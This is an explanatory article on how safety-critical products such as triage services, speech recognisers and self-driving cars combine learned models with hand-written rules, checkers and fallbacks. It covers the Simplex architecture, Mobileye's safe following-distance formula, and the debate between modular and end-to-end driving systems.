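# Rule-based components beside learned models in safety-critical products

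## How learned models and hand-written rules are combined in a product

Software that reads passports, transcribes speech, steers cars or sorts patients by urgency often combines learned models with rule-based components. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, it can learn to tell a 5 from an S without anyone writing instructions for doing so. People write the behaviour of a rule-based component themselves, for example as a grammar, formula, check digit or decision tree. A hybrid system uses both kinds of component at run time. An end-to-end system uses one jointly trained model to turn raw input into final output.

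Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families in India after childbirth and other hospital stays, has used a large language model to detect medical emergencies both on its own and combined with hand-written rules. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp and need to spot the patients who should go to a hospital immediately. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, in which the model used a list of danger signs to classify each message as an emergency or not. In June 2026 Noora switched to a hybrid. A language model still reads the message, but it only reports which of 184 listed symptoms the patient describes, plus context such as the trimester of pregnancy. Clinicians wrote 231 rules that determine from this information whether the case is an emergency. Under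 these rules, a seizure is always an emergency, while burning urination in pregnancy is one only with fever, and reduced fetal movement only from the second trimester on.

The symptom list that the model passes to the rules is an interface, meaning the point where one component hands data or authority to another, together with the assumptions about the other that are built into each. Noora's rules are built on the assumption that the patient has every symptom on the list. One pregnant woman asked what to do if there is swelling on a baby's lungs in the fifth month. The model put "breathing difficulty" on the list, and the rule for breathlessness raised an emergency, which would have been correct if the woman herself had been breathless.

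In driving, "end-to-end" has a second meaning. Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo uses it for training in which error signals flow back through the whole network, however many modules it has, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's driving network is end-to-end in this sense because the company trains its three learned modules together. The product as a whole is not end-to-end, because a separate onboard layer checks every trajectory the network proposes, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The meaning of "hybrid" also varies. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) applies it to driving systems that keep recognisable modules inside a jointly trained network, whether or not anybody wrote rules for them.

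### Where a rule can sit

A product can combine hand-written rules with a learned model in four ways. The rules can run before the model, limit what it may output, run after it, or take over if something goes wrong.

A filter placed before the model stops some inputs from reaching it. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, transcribes speech well but handles silence badly. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran one version on 42 clips of plain room tone, and it returned words for 61.9% of them. So developers put a voice-activity detector in front, which passes on only the stretches where someone seems to be talking. The detector is often a small learned model with a hand-written threshold. Aviation engineers are considering a stricter filter for cameras that find the runway during landing. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring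 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe a check that the aircraft's position, the weather or the brightness of the image lies within the conditions the engineers designed for. Even when that check works perfectly, the runway detector can fail, since models also make mistakes on inputs within those conditions.

A designer can limit the model's outputs instead of screening its inputs. comma.ai's driver-assistance software openpilot keeps steering within fixed bounds, whatever its learned model proposes, so that the car cannot change its path faster than the driver can react. According to the company's *Safety* page, the strongest permitted steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. In text-to-speech, the limit can be a list of readings. A string like "3/4" might be a fraction or a date, and *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language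 Model for Text Normalization* (2022) uses a hand-written grammar to produce all the readings it allows and a neural language model to pick the one that fits the sentence. The telephone-triage system in *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) goes further by leaving the final decision to a rule. The model selects a nursing guideline and answers its questions about the caller, and the first positive answer determines the level of care.

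A checker accepts or rejects the model's output before that output takes effect. Companies tend to call it a guardrail or a validation layer. Passport-reading software includes a very small one, which uses the check digits in the passport's machine-readable lines. As Doubango's *Data validation* explains, the software multiplies the digits of a field by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation, adds the products and compares the last digit of the sum with the printed check digit. A mismatch means that the software misread something or that the document is faulty.

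A checker can miss a harmful error, or it can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct output. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the phrases that Whisper invents over sounds with no speech in them and found that two phrases made up about 35% of the total. A program that deletes known phrases from transcripts therefore removes many inventions easily, but it also deletes real speech when someone does say "thank you for watching". Misses are harder to see. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) sorts the ways a language model's reply can fail into six kinds, such as a wrong format or a statement with no support in the source. Rules can tell five of them apart. The sixth, "plausible but wrong", can't be detected from the reply alone, so catching it takes outside evidence, a second reader or a person.

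A checker can include learned components. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, although the layer tests each trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic laws, and the company does not say how much of it is hand-written. Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA propose a checker that combines a learned monitor, which estimates how far to trust the driving model, with a separate evaluator that uses rules and physics to reject unsafe trajectories.

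The fallback is what the product does after the checker rejects something. At a passport gate, it may be another scan or referral to an officer at a desk. In the triage calls that Handschuh and colleagues describe, rules choose each question, a language model phrases it, and a nurse takes over the call when an emergency sign appears. NVIDIA (2025) describes a car design in which guardrails send the controls either the end-to-end model's validated plan or a fallback plan. A checker without a fallback can only raise an alarm, so the two are nearly always used together, and the fallback's quality matters as much as the checker's.

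Real products use these parts in layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual order for products built on language models: a filter for known text patterns that needs little computation, then a learned classifier that labels the text safe or unsafe, then validators for business rules and output format. A further layer steers the dialogue where problems can build up over several turns. Handschuh and colleagues catalogue thirteen ways to couple a language model with rules, and some don't fit neatly into any of the four places, such as a model that drafts new rules for a person to adopt.

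### What a checker costs and what it saves

Take a model that makes a harmful error on a share p of its inputs. With no checker, and with the harm of one uncaught error as the unit, the risk per input is simply p. Now add a checker. It misses a share m of the harmful errors, and those do their full harm, which contributes pm. It catches the rest, p(1 − m), and each catch triggers the fallback. Fallbacks are not free: a car that brakes hard can cause a rear-end crash, and a family sent to hospital for nothing may lose a day's wages. Call the harm of one fallback r, as a fraction of the harm of an uncaught error. Finally, the checker rejects a share f of the correct outputs, and each of those false alarms costs r as well. Added together:

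risk = p[m + (1 − m)r] + (1 − p)fr

Suppose the model makes a harmful error once in 10,000 inputs (p = 0.0001), and the checker misses one error in ten (m = 0.1) and rejects one correct output in a thousand (f = 0.001). These illustrative numbers don't come from a real product. Over a million inputs, the model makes 100 harmful errors. The checker catches 90, misses 10 and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The outcome then depends on r.

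| Harm per million inputs, in uncaught errors | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker misses | 10 | 10 |
| Fallbacks after the 90 errors it catches | 0.9 | 9 |
| Fallbacks after 1,000 false alarms | 10 | 100 |
| Total with the checker | about 21 | about 119 |
| Total without it | 100 | 100 |

The checker lowers the risk per input from 0.0001 to about 0.00002 if the fallback is mild, but raises it to about 0.00012 if the fallback is ten times as harmful. The checker leaves the risk unchanged at r = 0.083, which is also the share of its alarms that are real (90 out of 1,090). In general, a checker lowers the risk only when the harm of a fallback, as a fraction of the harm of an uncaught error, is smaller than the share of alarms that are real.

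A checker that is clearly worth having can become a small liability when the model improves. Suppose the model improves tenfold, to one harmful error in 100,000 outputs, and nothing else changes. With the mild fallback, the checker now prevents 9 errors per million outputs but still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so the total harm is equivalent to about 11 errors, compared with 10 without the checker. Adding more checks has a similar effect. Five independent checks, each with f = 0.001, reject about 5,000 correct outputs per million. Even if together they caught all 100 of the original errors, they would reduce total harm only if the fallback were less than about a fiftieth as harmful as an error.

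Littlewood and Rushby used similar accounting before today's learned models, in *Reliability of Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They calculated the risk of an aircraft subsystem in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel, adding the risk from failures the monitor misses to the risk from alarms it raises for no reason. A monitor, they wrote, "brings with it the new risk" of needless action. They also kept a separate term for failures that start in something both parts share, such as a sensor. The formula above includes those failures in m, so m depends on both the model and the checker. A checker that uses the same faulty camera as the model will miss far more of that model's errors than its score on a test bench suggests. Researchers on machine-learning monitors measure much the same quantities under other names. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine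 Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) calls the hazard that a monitor removes its safety gain, the hazard left over the residual hazard, and the loss of useful output the availability cost.

The value of r can change from one minute to the next. Littlewood and Rushby recount American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays. This endangered the aircraft because the pilots were recovering from a stall; in level flight it might have been only a nuisance. Littlewood and Rushby reckon that a false warning about fuel distribution would do little harm by comparison, because pilots would work through their standard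 troubleshooting procedures.

The formula also omits any fault that the added part itself introduces. For example, Pitale and colleagues concede that their safety layers add computation that could delay a car's response. A safeguard can also be lost without anyone deciding to remove it. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models in production, lacks the silence and confidence thresholds that Whisper's own decoding code applies, so a team that moves Whisper to vLLM loses those protections. The value of m is then 1, but the designers may still be calculating with 0.1.

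It is an open question whether rules around a learned model contain its failures and make the product auditable, or only move the risk to the connections between parts. One camp looks to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller can take over from a complex one. This camp holds that a small part people can check thoroughly limits the harm a large unchecked part can do. Another camp would train one system and drop most of the rules, because hand-written modules discard information that a jointly trained network could use. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said of the company's earlier modular approach that "codifying human values was really difficult". A third, more cautious camp expects the added rules to shift failures to the interfaces, so that the product can do harm even when every part works as its builders intended.

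## The case for containment: a simple checked part can limit a complex unchecked one

Containment lets a small component that engineers can fully check overrule a large learned model that nobody can fully check. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Sha had aircraft and medical devices in mind, and engineers now apply the same idea to cars driven by learned models.

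### Why deployers keep rules

Learned models make rare but sometimes grave errors, and testing finds them slowly. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, built its safety rules on that argument. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. To observe a rate of one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about a billion hours, or some thirty billion miles. A shorter test could miss a clearly unsafe car. A car that kills someone once every 100 million hours on average, ten times the target rate, has a 37% chance of completing 100 million hours of testing without a death. Any change to the software also creates a new system, so the company would have to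 start counting again.

How much this argument proves depends on the safety target. Showing that a car is about as safe as a human driver takes roughly a thousandth of the distance, and Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Mobileye's standard now has two parts, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) set out in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. A self-driving system should fail no more often than human drivers do, and it should eliminate unreasonable risk, because people judge drivers by the care they take as well as by how often they crash. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also want companies to be open about where reasonable risk ends, and the most direct way is to write that boundary as a rule.

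People already know exactly some of the things a model would otherwise have to learn from data, such as that braking distance grows with the square of speed, or which weights a passport's check digit uses. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) includes the company's driving-safety rules among these, describing them as principles that "don't need to be learned".

When a written rule is wrong, a person can correct it without collecting examples or retraining anything. Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, makes a related point about the company in *Compound AI*. If the parts of a driving system have clear interfaces, engineers can more easily tell which part caused a fault, and they can improve that part on its own.

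Dangerous situations are rare, so there is also little data on them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, observe that end-to-end systems may need a hundred times more data for a slight gain. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, describe the design choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model with few built-in assumptions has high variance because it depends heavily on the examples it was trained on. A written rule has no variance, but if it is wrong, it has a bias that no amount of data will correct. Mobileye and GM both build the kind of system they recommend, and Agarwal gives no measurements, so these claims are better evidence of why the companies keep structure than of whether it works.

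Engineers can also prove things about a small rule that they can't yet prove about a large network. There are methods for verifying neural networks directly, but according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), they take too much computation for networks of the size that self-driving cars use. The rest of the case for containment depends on this difference.

### The Simplex architecture

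Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. To get the fast program's speed without losing correctness, Sha runs it inside a verified shell that lets it rearrange the items on a list but never add, delete or alter one. When the fast program finishes, the shell reads through the list once to check that it is in order. If it is, the system outputs that list. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program does the sorting. The result is correct however bad the fast program is, and Sha points out that even a person sorting by hand could take the fast program's place.

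The ban on altering items matters as much as the check for order, because without it a faulty program could pass the check by returning a list of identical numbers.

Sorting is an easy case, because checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Often nobody can check in this way whether a steering command is correct. The Simplex architecture asks something easier: if the system carries out this command, could a simple controller still keep it stable? The design has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and switching logic that chooses between them. Each decision goes as follows:

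1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switching logic works out what state the system would be in after carrying out the command.
3. If the system would still be within its stability margin, where the simple controller can keep control, the command goes ahead. Nobody needs to know whether it was the best command.
4. If the command might take the system outside that margin, the switching logic rejects it and the simple controller takes over.

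Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle. The complex part can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients can press a button for more morphine. Sha treats the patient as the unverified component, and the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient requests.

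Under this design, engineers focus their verification on the small parts. According to Sha, they still have to verify that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one or the switching logic, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have planned for. Adding a second complex system that is built differently doesn't offer the same assurance. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises an earlier paper in which Sha found that diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture, and that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

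Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, tried the Simplex architecture on a laboratory testbed where cars sometimes collided. After Crenshaw rebuilt the vision system using this design, it reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported its confidence, so other components could stop a car whose location was uncertain. This was a clear improvement, but one wrong report in a hundred would be far too many on a public road.

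### The guarantee and its assumptions

Bansal and colleagues, who include Sha, state the guarantee as a theorem. At each moment, some of the actions open to a system are safe and others are not. The system never takes an unsafe action, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The check is sound. Whenever it accepts an action, the action really is safe.
- A safe action always exists. The system starts in a state where the simple part can find a safe action, and taking that action always leads to another such state.
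- The check is valid in the present situation. The system is operating under the conditions for which its engineers established the other assumptions.

Every action the system takes comes from either the model or the simple part. An action from the model must have passed the check, and a sound check accepts only safe actions. An action from the simple part is safe by assumption. The system therefore takes only safe actions. Bansal and colleagues have one more case, because their checker can have the model propose another action before overruling it, but the new proposal has to pass the same check.

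The proof does not depend on the model, so the theorem would still hold if a company retrained the model, replaced it or discovered that it was much worse than expected. This makes containment very attractive to companies that update their models often.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker is useful, though, because a sound checker never accepts an unsafe action but may reject any number of safe ones. If it rejected every action, it would still be sound, but the car would never move. The theorem also covers only a single decision. To protect a whole journey, the checker must reject any action that would leave the system in a state with no safe action left. Sha's test does this because it checks the state a command leads to.

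To apply the theorem to a car, Bansal and colleagues need a simple part whose abilities they can calculate. Their obstacle detector uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and finds objects by geometry instead of learning. For each distance, they calculate how tall an object must be for the detector to be guaranteed to find it. From this they derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the model misses a critical obstacle and the detector finds it, the car brakes.

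The guarantee holds only if obstacles stand still or move away, the sensors work and the brakes respond. Bansal and colleagues argue that it still covers driving on highways with a barrier between opposing lanes, but they leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

### A rule small enough to check: the safe following distance

Mobileye's rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, deal with moving traffic. They require that the car never be to blame for a crash, so long as other road users stay within reasonable limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't require absolute safety, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't rule out that a neighbour will swerve into it, and a car that avoided every such situation would have to stay parked. They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics, including not cutting in recklessly, taking care where visibility is poor and,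 the simplest, not hitting someone from behind.

The rule is based on the worst reasonable case. One car is following another when the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car accelerates during its response time, then brakes gently. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch.

A car that brakes from speed s at a constant rate b takes s/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is s/2, so it travels s²/(2b). Call the rear car's speed v, the front car's speed w, the response time t, the rear car's acceleration a, its gentle braking b and the front car's hard braking B. During the response time, the rear car covers vt + at²/2 and reaches a speed of v + at. It then needs (v + at)²/(2b) to stop, while the front car needs only w²/(2B). The safe gap is the difference:

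d = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If this is negative, the safe gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once their speeds match, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other, when the front car brakes hard at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. In that time it accelerates at 3 m/s², covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s. It then brakes gently at 4 m/s² and needs another 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The rear car therefore has to keep about 43 metres back, which is 2.2 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

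RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too short. After its response time, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which follows these rules never hits the one in front. When the danger begins, the gap is still just long enough for the car to stop. Each episode ends with a safe gap or a standstill, so the same argument applies to the next one. The car doesn't have to guess what the driver ahead intends, as Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* points out, because the formula already allows for the worst reasonable behaviour.

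The rule is short enough for outsiders to check, and Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe pointed out a mistake in it on LinkedIn. The original derivation assumed that the rear car travelled for the whole response time at the speed it reached at the end. Braun (2018) worked through the correction in *Minimum safe distance*. The mistake made the gap longer than necessary, and therefore still safe, by at²/2, which is 37.5 centimetres in the example. The current version of the formula has the right term, and the correction required no retraining.

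In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars moving along a lane don't collide if they follow the rule. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the key step is to show that the rear car's stopping point always lies behind the front car's. They then turned the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof. They also derived monitors that compare the cars' actual motion with the model to detect when the proof no longer applies.

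No proof can settle whether the numbers fit the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state plainly that if the front car brakes harder than B, their proof breaks and there might be an accident. Suppose that the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and that the rear car behaves as badly as the formula allows. The rear car then hits it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). Allowing for harder braking makes such crashes rarer, but it lengthens the gap:

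| Hardest braking allowed for in the front car | Safe gap at 20 m/s | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1.7 s |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 2.4 s |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 68 m | 3.4 s |

The rear car's brakes matter even more. If a robotic car can reliably brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe following distance falls from 43 metres to about 24. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since each one is a judgement about how people drive and how cautious a society wants its cars to be.

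### What companies say they run

NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA comes close to Sha's design. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end model does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel and adds guardrails. On its page about the software, the company describes the safety stack as safety-certified and built for perception and planning, so it doesn't only inspect the model's plans. The system is level 2, so the human driver has to supervise it and is a further fallback. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, gave the reason for such safeguards in an NVIDIA announcement. End-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", the method of testing each part and concluding from the results that the whole is safe.

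GM sets limits on the model's output. In Agarwal's account, one network trained end to end processes the sensor data, and decoders turn some of its internal state into things people can read, such as a map and the tracks of other road users. Guardrails then test each trajectory against physics, the drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal concedes that guardrails alone don't make an end-to-end model easier to understand or validate, which is why GM adds the decoders. But the guardrails can use the decoders' output, so if the network misses a pedestrian, a guardrail that relies on that output will miss the pedestrian too.

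Mobileye relies more on diversity. It keeps sensing, planning and acting as separate components with their own models, and uses RSS for the safety rules. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains that cameras form one sensing channel, radar and lidar form another, and each channel builds a full model of the surroundings. The company arranges its subsystems as a primary, a guardian and a fallback, so the whole system fails only if at least two of them fail. A cruder scheme, in which a car brakes whenever any one of three sensors signals it to, would make the car brake needlessly three times as often as it would with one sensor, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. Schwiger (2026) reported in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that Mobileye is also adding slower reasoning about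 context, which it keeps separate from fast safety-critical decisions.

Waymo's checker is harder to classify because it enforces fixed limits, but the company calls it AI-based. Waymo's driving network produces trajectories along with a readable description of objects and road layout. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, that description makes it possible to validate a trajectory during the drive. In August 2026, Waymo named reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) among the validation layer's techniques.

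"Rule-based" therefore no longer describes every checker. People set the limits in Waymo's layer, but a learned component may judge whether a trajectory breaks them. Sha's argument is weaker for such a checker, because engineers can't prove a large learned component sound as Strauss and Mitsch did for following distance. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the network that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so the separation may be incomplete.

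The four companies' descriptions of these designs don't give figures for how often the checked part intervenes or how many crashes it has prevented. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but that figure is for the whole product and doesn't show how much the validation layer contributed.

### Which assumption each critic attacks

The cautious camp, which expects the risk to move to the interfaces, mainly disputes that the check is sound. A checker that gets its information from the same sensor or network as the model can share the model's errors. Bansal and colleagues prove that a checker loses its guarantee if it uses data from upstream of the model it guards. Certifying the checker doesn't remove this problem if the certificate covers only the checker's own code.

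People who would train one system and drop most of the rules dispute the assumption of validity. Rules hold under the conditions their writers thought of, but driving also involves conditions they did not foresee. Elluswamy's complaint that human values were hard to codify goes further, because a check can be sound under the theorem only if someone has first written down which actions are safe. Waymo partly agrees and criticises "brittle human priors" inside driving models, though it keeps a validation layer outside them. Validity failed on Flight 903, where a monitor mistook a real emergency for a data fault.

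Other critics doubt that a safe action always exists. In driving, that action is usually braking. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), needless braking is uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as other drivers keep safe distances. Under the RSS formula, with the braking and acceleration values from the example, a human driver at 20 m/s who takes one second to respond would have to stay 63 metres back. The two-second rule leaves only 40 metres, so a driver who follows it could still hit a car that brakes hard without need.

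## The case for one learned system: hand-written modules lose information

Tesla once built its driving software from separate modules, partly because they were easier to debug. It has since moved to a single neural network that takes in camera video and a few other signals, such as speed and navigation instructions, and outputs steering and acceleration commands about 36 times a second. Wayve, a British company, also trains one network from sensors to motion. Both companies argue that hand-written code between the sensors and the controls makes a car drive worse, and that more engineering won't fix this.

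### Preferences that are hard to write as rules

*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) gives braking as an example. A car approaching an obstacle can brake late and hard or early and gently. Both avoid the collision, but passengers find late braking uncomfortable and early braking slow, and the best moment to brake depends on the speed and the situation.

Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes a harder case. A Tesla on a two-way road reaches a large puddle that it can avoid only by crossing into the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane would conflict with a rule against driving through puddles. If the lane rule always takes priority, the car drives through every puddle, however deep, and if the puddle rule does, the car crosses even when traffic is coming. An engineer could allow crossing only when no car is coming,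 but the lane can look empty because a bend hides oncoming cars. In Elluswamy's clip, the road is visible far ahead and the oncoming lane is clear, so the car drives around the puddle.

A rule can handle part of this decision. Suppose going round the puddle takes 5 seconds at 10 m/s and oncoming traffic travels at 20 m/s at most. The car covers 50 metres in the wrong lane while an oncoming car could cover 100, so the car needs a clear view of at least 150 metres. Mobileye's safe following distance uses the same kind of worst-case reasoning. The rule can't determine whether avoiding this puddle is worth five seconds in the wrong lane. The example is a good argument against writing the whole driving policy by hand, but a much weaker one against putting a hand-written limit on a learned policy.

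Elluswamy's other favourite clips involve birds. In one, the car waits for some chickens, including a straggler, to cross. In another, it backs up and drives round geese that are standing still. The cue is how the birds move their legs, and Elluswamy asks whether engineers are supposed to build a chicken-leg detector.

### What a list of objects leaves out

According to Understanding AI, a programmer decided how early self-driving systems represented each object. A vehicle's entry might contain its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. The planning module never received anything else the cameras had picked up. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agrees with Tesla on this point. He told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

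A hand-written module can also lose information about the kinds of objects it is designed to report. For example, a perception module might estimate an 80% probability that a shape beside a parked van is a pedestrian. To avoid reporting objects that aren't there, its engineers have set it to report only those with a probability of at least 90%. The planner therefore receives a list without the pedestrian and drives as if the probability were zero.

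For illustration, hitting a pedestrian has a harm of 1,000, slowing down has a harm of 1, and a car that carries on will hit anyone who is there. If the probability of a pedestrian is 80%, carrying on has an expected harm of 800, so the car should slow down. It should also slow down at any other probability above 0.1%. Hard braking with a lorry close behind might have a harm of 100, and then it is worth doing only above 10%. The right threshold depends on which action the planner is considering, but the perception module has to apply one threshold before anyone knows the action. A threshold of 0.1% would fill the list with pedestrians who aren't there, and the car would hardly move.

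Passing the 80% along with the object would fix this case, but not every case. Suppose the car has glimpsed one person walking behind the van, who will step out at either the front or the back, with a 50% chance of each. The list now has a pedestrian at the front (50%) and a pedestrian at the back (50%). A planner that treats the entries as independent calculates a 25% chance that nobody steps out, although somebody certainly will. To prevent this, the engineers would also have to pass on how each entry depends on the others, and the number of combinations doubles with every uncertain object. In a second talk in June, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) accepted that engineers can technically pass on probability distributions, but doubted that this works well in practice. Waymo compromises by keeping modules but letting training determine what passes between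 them.

This is an argument against hand-written interfaces inside the driving process. A checker placed after the network doesn't deprive the network of information, since the network has already used everything the cameras recorded. Information is lost only when the checker rejects a plan, because the car then acts on the checker's simpler picture of the road.

### Joint training and the bitter lesson

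Elluswamy argues for training everything together because "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. A gradient measures how much a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the final error. Engineers who train a detector separately might score it on the share of objects it finds, so that missing a car parked in a side street counts as much as missing a child at the kerb. Joint training measures the error in the driving, so it improves perception most where mistakes most affect the driving. Waymo also gets this benefit by training its three modules together, so the benefit isn't an argument for a single undivided network.

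The broader argument comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. Elluswamy says Tesla is "on the right side of the bitter lesson" because it relies on larger networks, more data and more computing power instead of hand-engineered processes.

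Both companies offer evidence that their networks generalise. According to Elluswamy, Tesla had no Chinese training data when it first shipped its software to China, and customers' videos show cars there reversing along narrow mountain roads to let others pass. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall recalls that Wayve gave journalists rides in Tokyo in September 2025, four months after it first drove there. Kendall also describes a road worker rolling out some sort of carpet by a pedestrian crossing, a scene no programmer would have written a rule for.

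The companies chose these examples and gave no failure rates. The examples are good evidence that a network can handle roads it has never seen, but they don't show how often it fails on them. Mistakes also did less harm in Sutton's fields, since a chess program that blunders can play again. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's software chief, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar.

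### The reply: structure cuts the data needed

Mobileye's leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, argued against end-to-end training years before Tesla switched to it. Their 2016 paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, starts from the testing problem behind Mobileye's safety rules. Confirming that a whole system fails less than once in a billion situations requires testing it in on the order of a billion situations.

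Dividing the system into parts changes this. Suppose a collision requires two things at once: the detector misses a vehicle, and that vehicle is somewhere dangerous, such as directly ahead. The chance of a collision is then

P(vehicle in a dangerous place) × P(miss, given that it is there)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses nearby vehicles no more often than vehicles in general. Engineers can then measure its misses on every vehicle in view, without waiting for near-collisions. A rare farm vehicle, for example, appears much more often at the roadside than directly ahead, so the detector can learn to recognise it before meeting one in its path. Engineers need even less data when the system fails only if several parts fail together. If three parts each fail once in a million times, almost independently, all three fail together about once in 10¹⁸.

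That last figure no longer holds if the parts share a weakness. For example, if the same fog blinds all three, they fail together once in a million times.

The proof also requires that the car almost never fails while all its modules are working properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat such failures as beyond anyone's control and give a burst tyre as an example. But the car also fails in this way when it drives on despite the pedestrian below the threshold, since the detector and the planner both meet their specifications. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the information losses Elluswamy complains about almost never cause a failure.

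In 2024 Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledged those losses as a form of bias, since a description of the road may be too poor to reflect reality. They replied that an end-to-end network is also biased, because it has to fit on the car's computer, and that Waymo's record proves an engineered system's bias can be small enough. They also pointed to a compromise, in which a company trains its network to produce a description of the surroundings alongside the driving commands. The network then learns what a vehicle is from far fewer examples, but its driving decisions don't have to pass through the description. Elluswamy agrees that such outputs can help a network learn the correct controls, and confirms that Tesla's network can produce them.

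### How long the rare cases take

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also calculated what it would take to remove failures through data alone. Mobileye's target with carmakers is one critical failure in 10 million hours of driving. Tesla's software was then at roughly one in 10 hours, on public data from drivers. They imagined that Tesla had somehow reached one in a million hours and asked how long the last tenfold improvement would take:

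1. A million cars each drive for an hour a day, so the fleet has one failure a day.
2. The failures come from 1,000 different rare situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours.
3. After each failure, the company retrains the network. That situation never causes a failure again, and nothing else gets worse.
4. To cut the failure rate tenfold, the company has to remove 900 of the 1,000 situations.

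At one a day, this takes 900 days, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz round to about three years.

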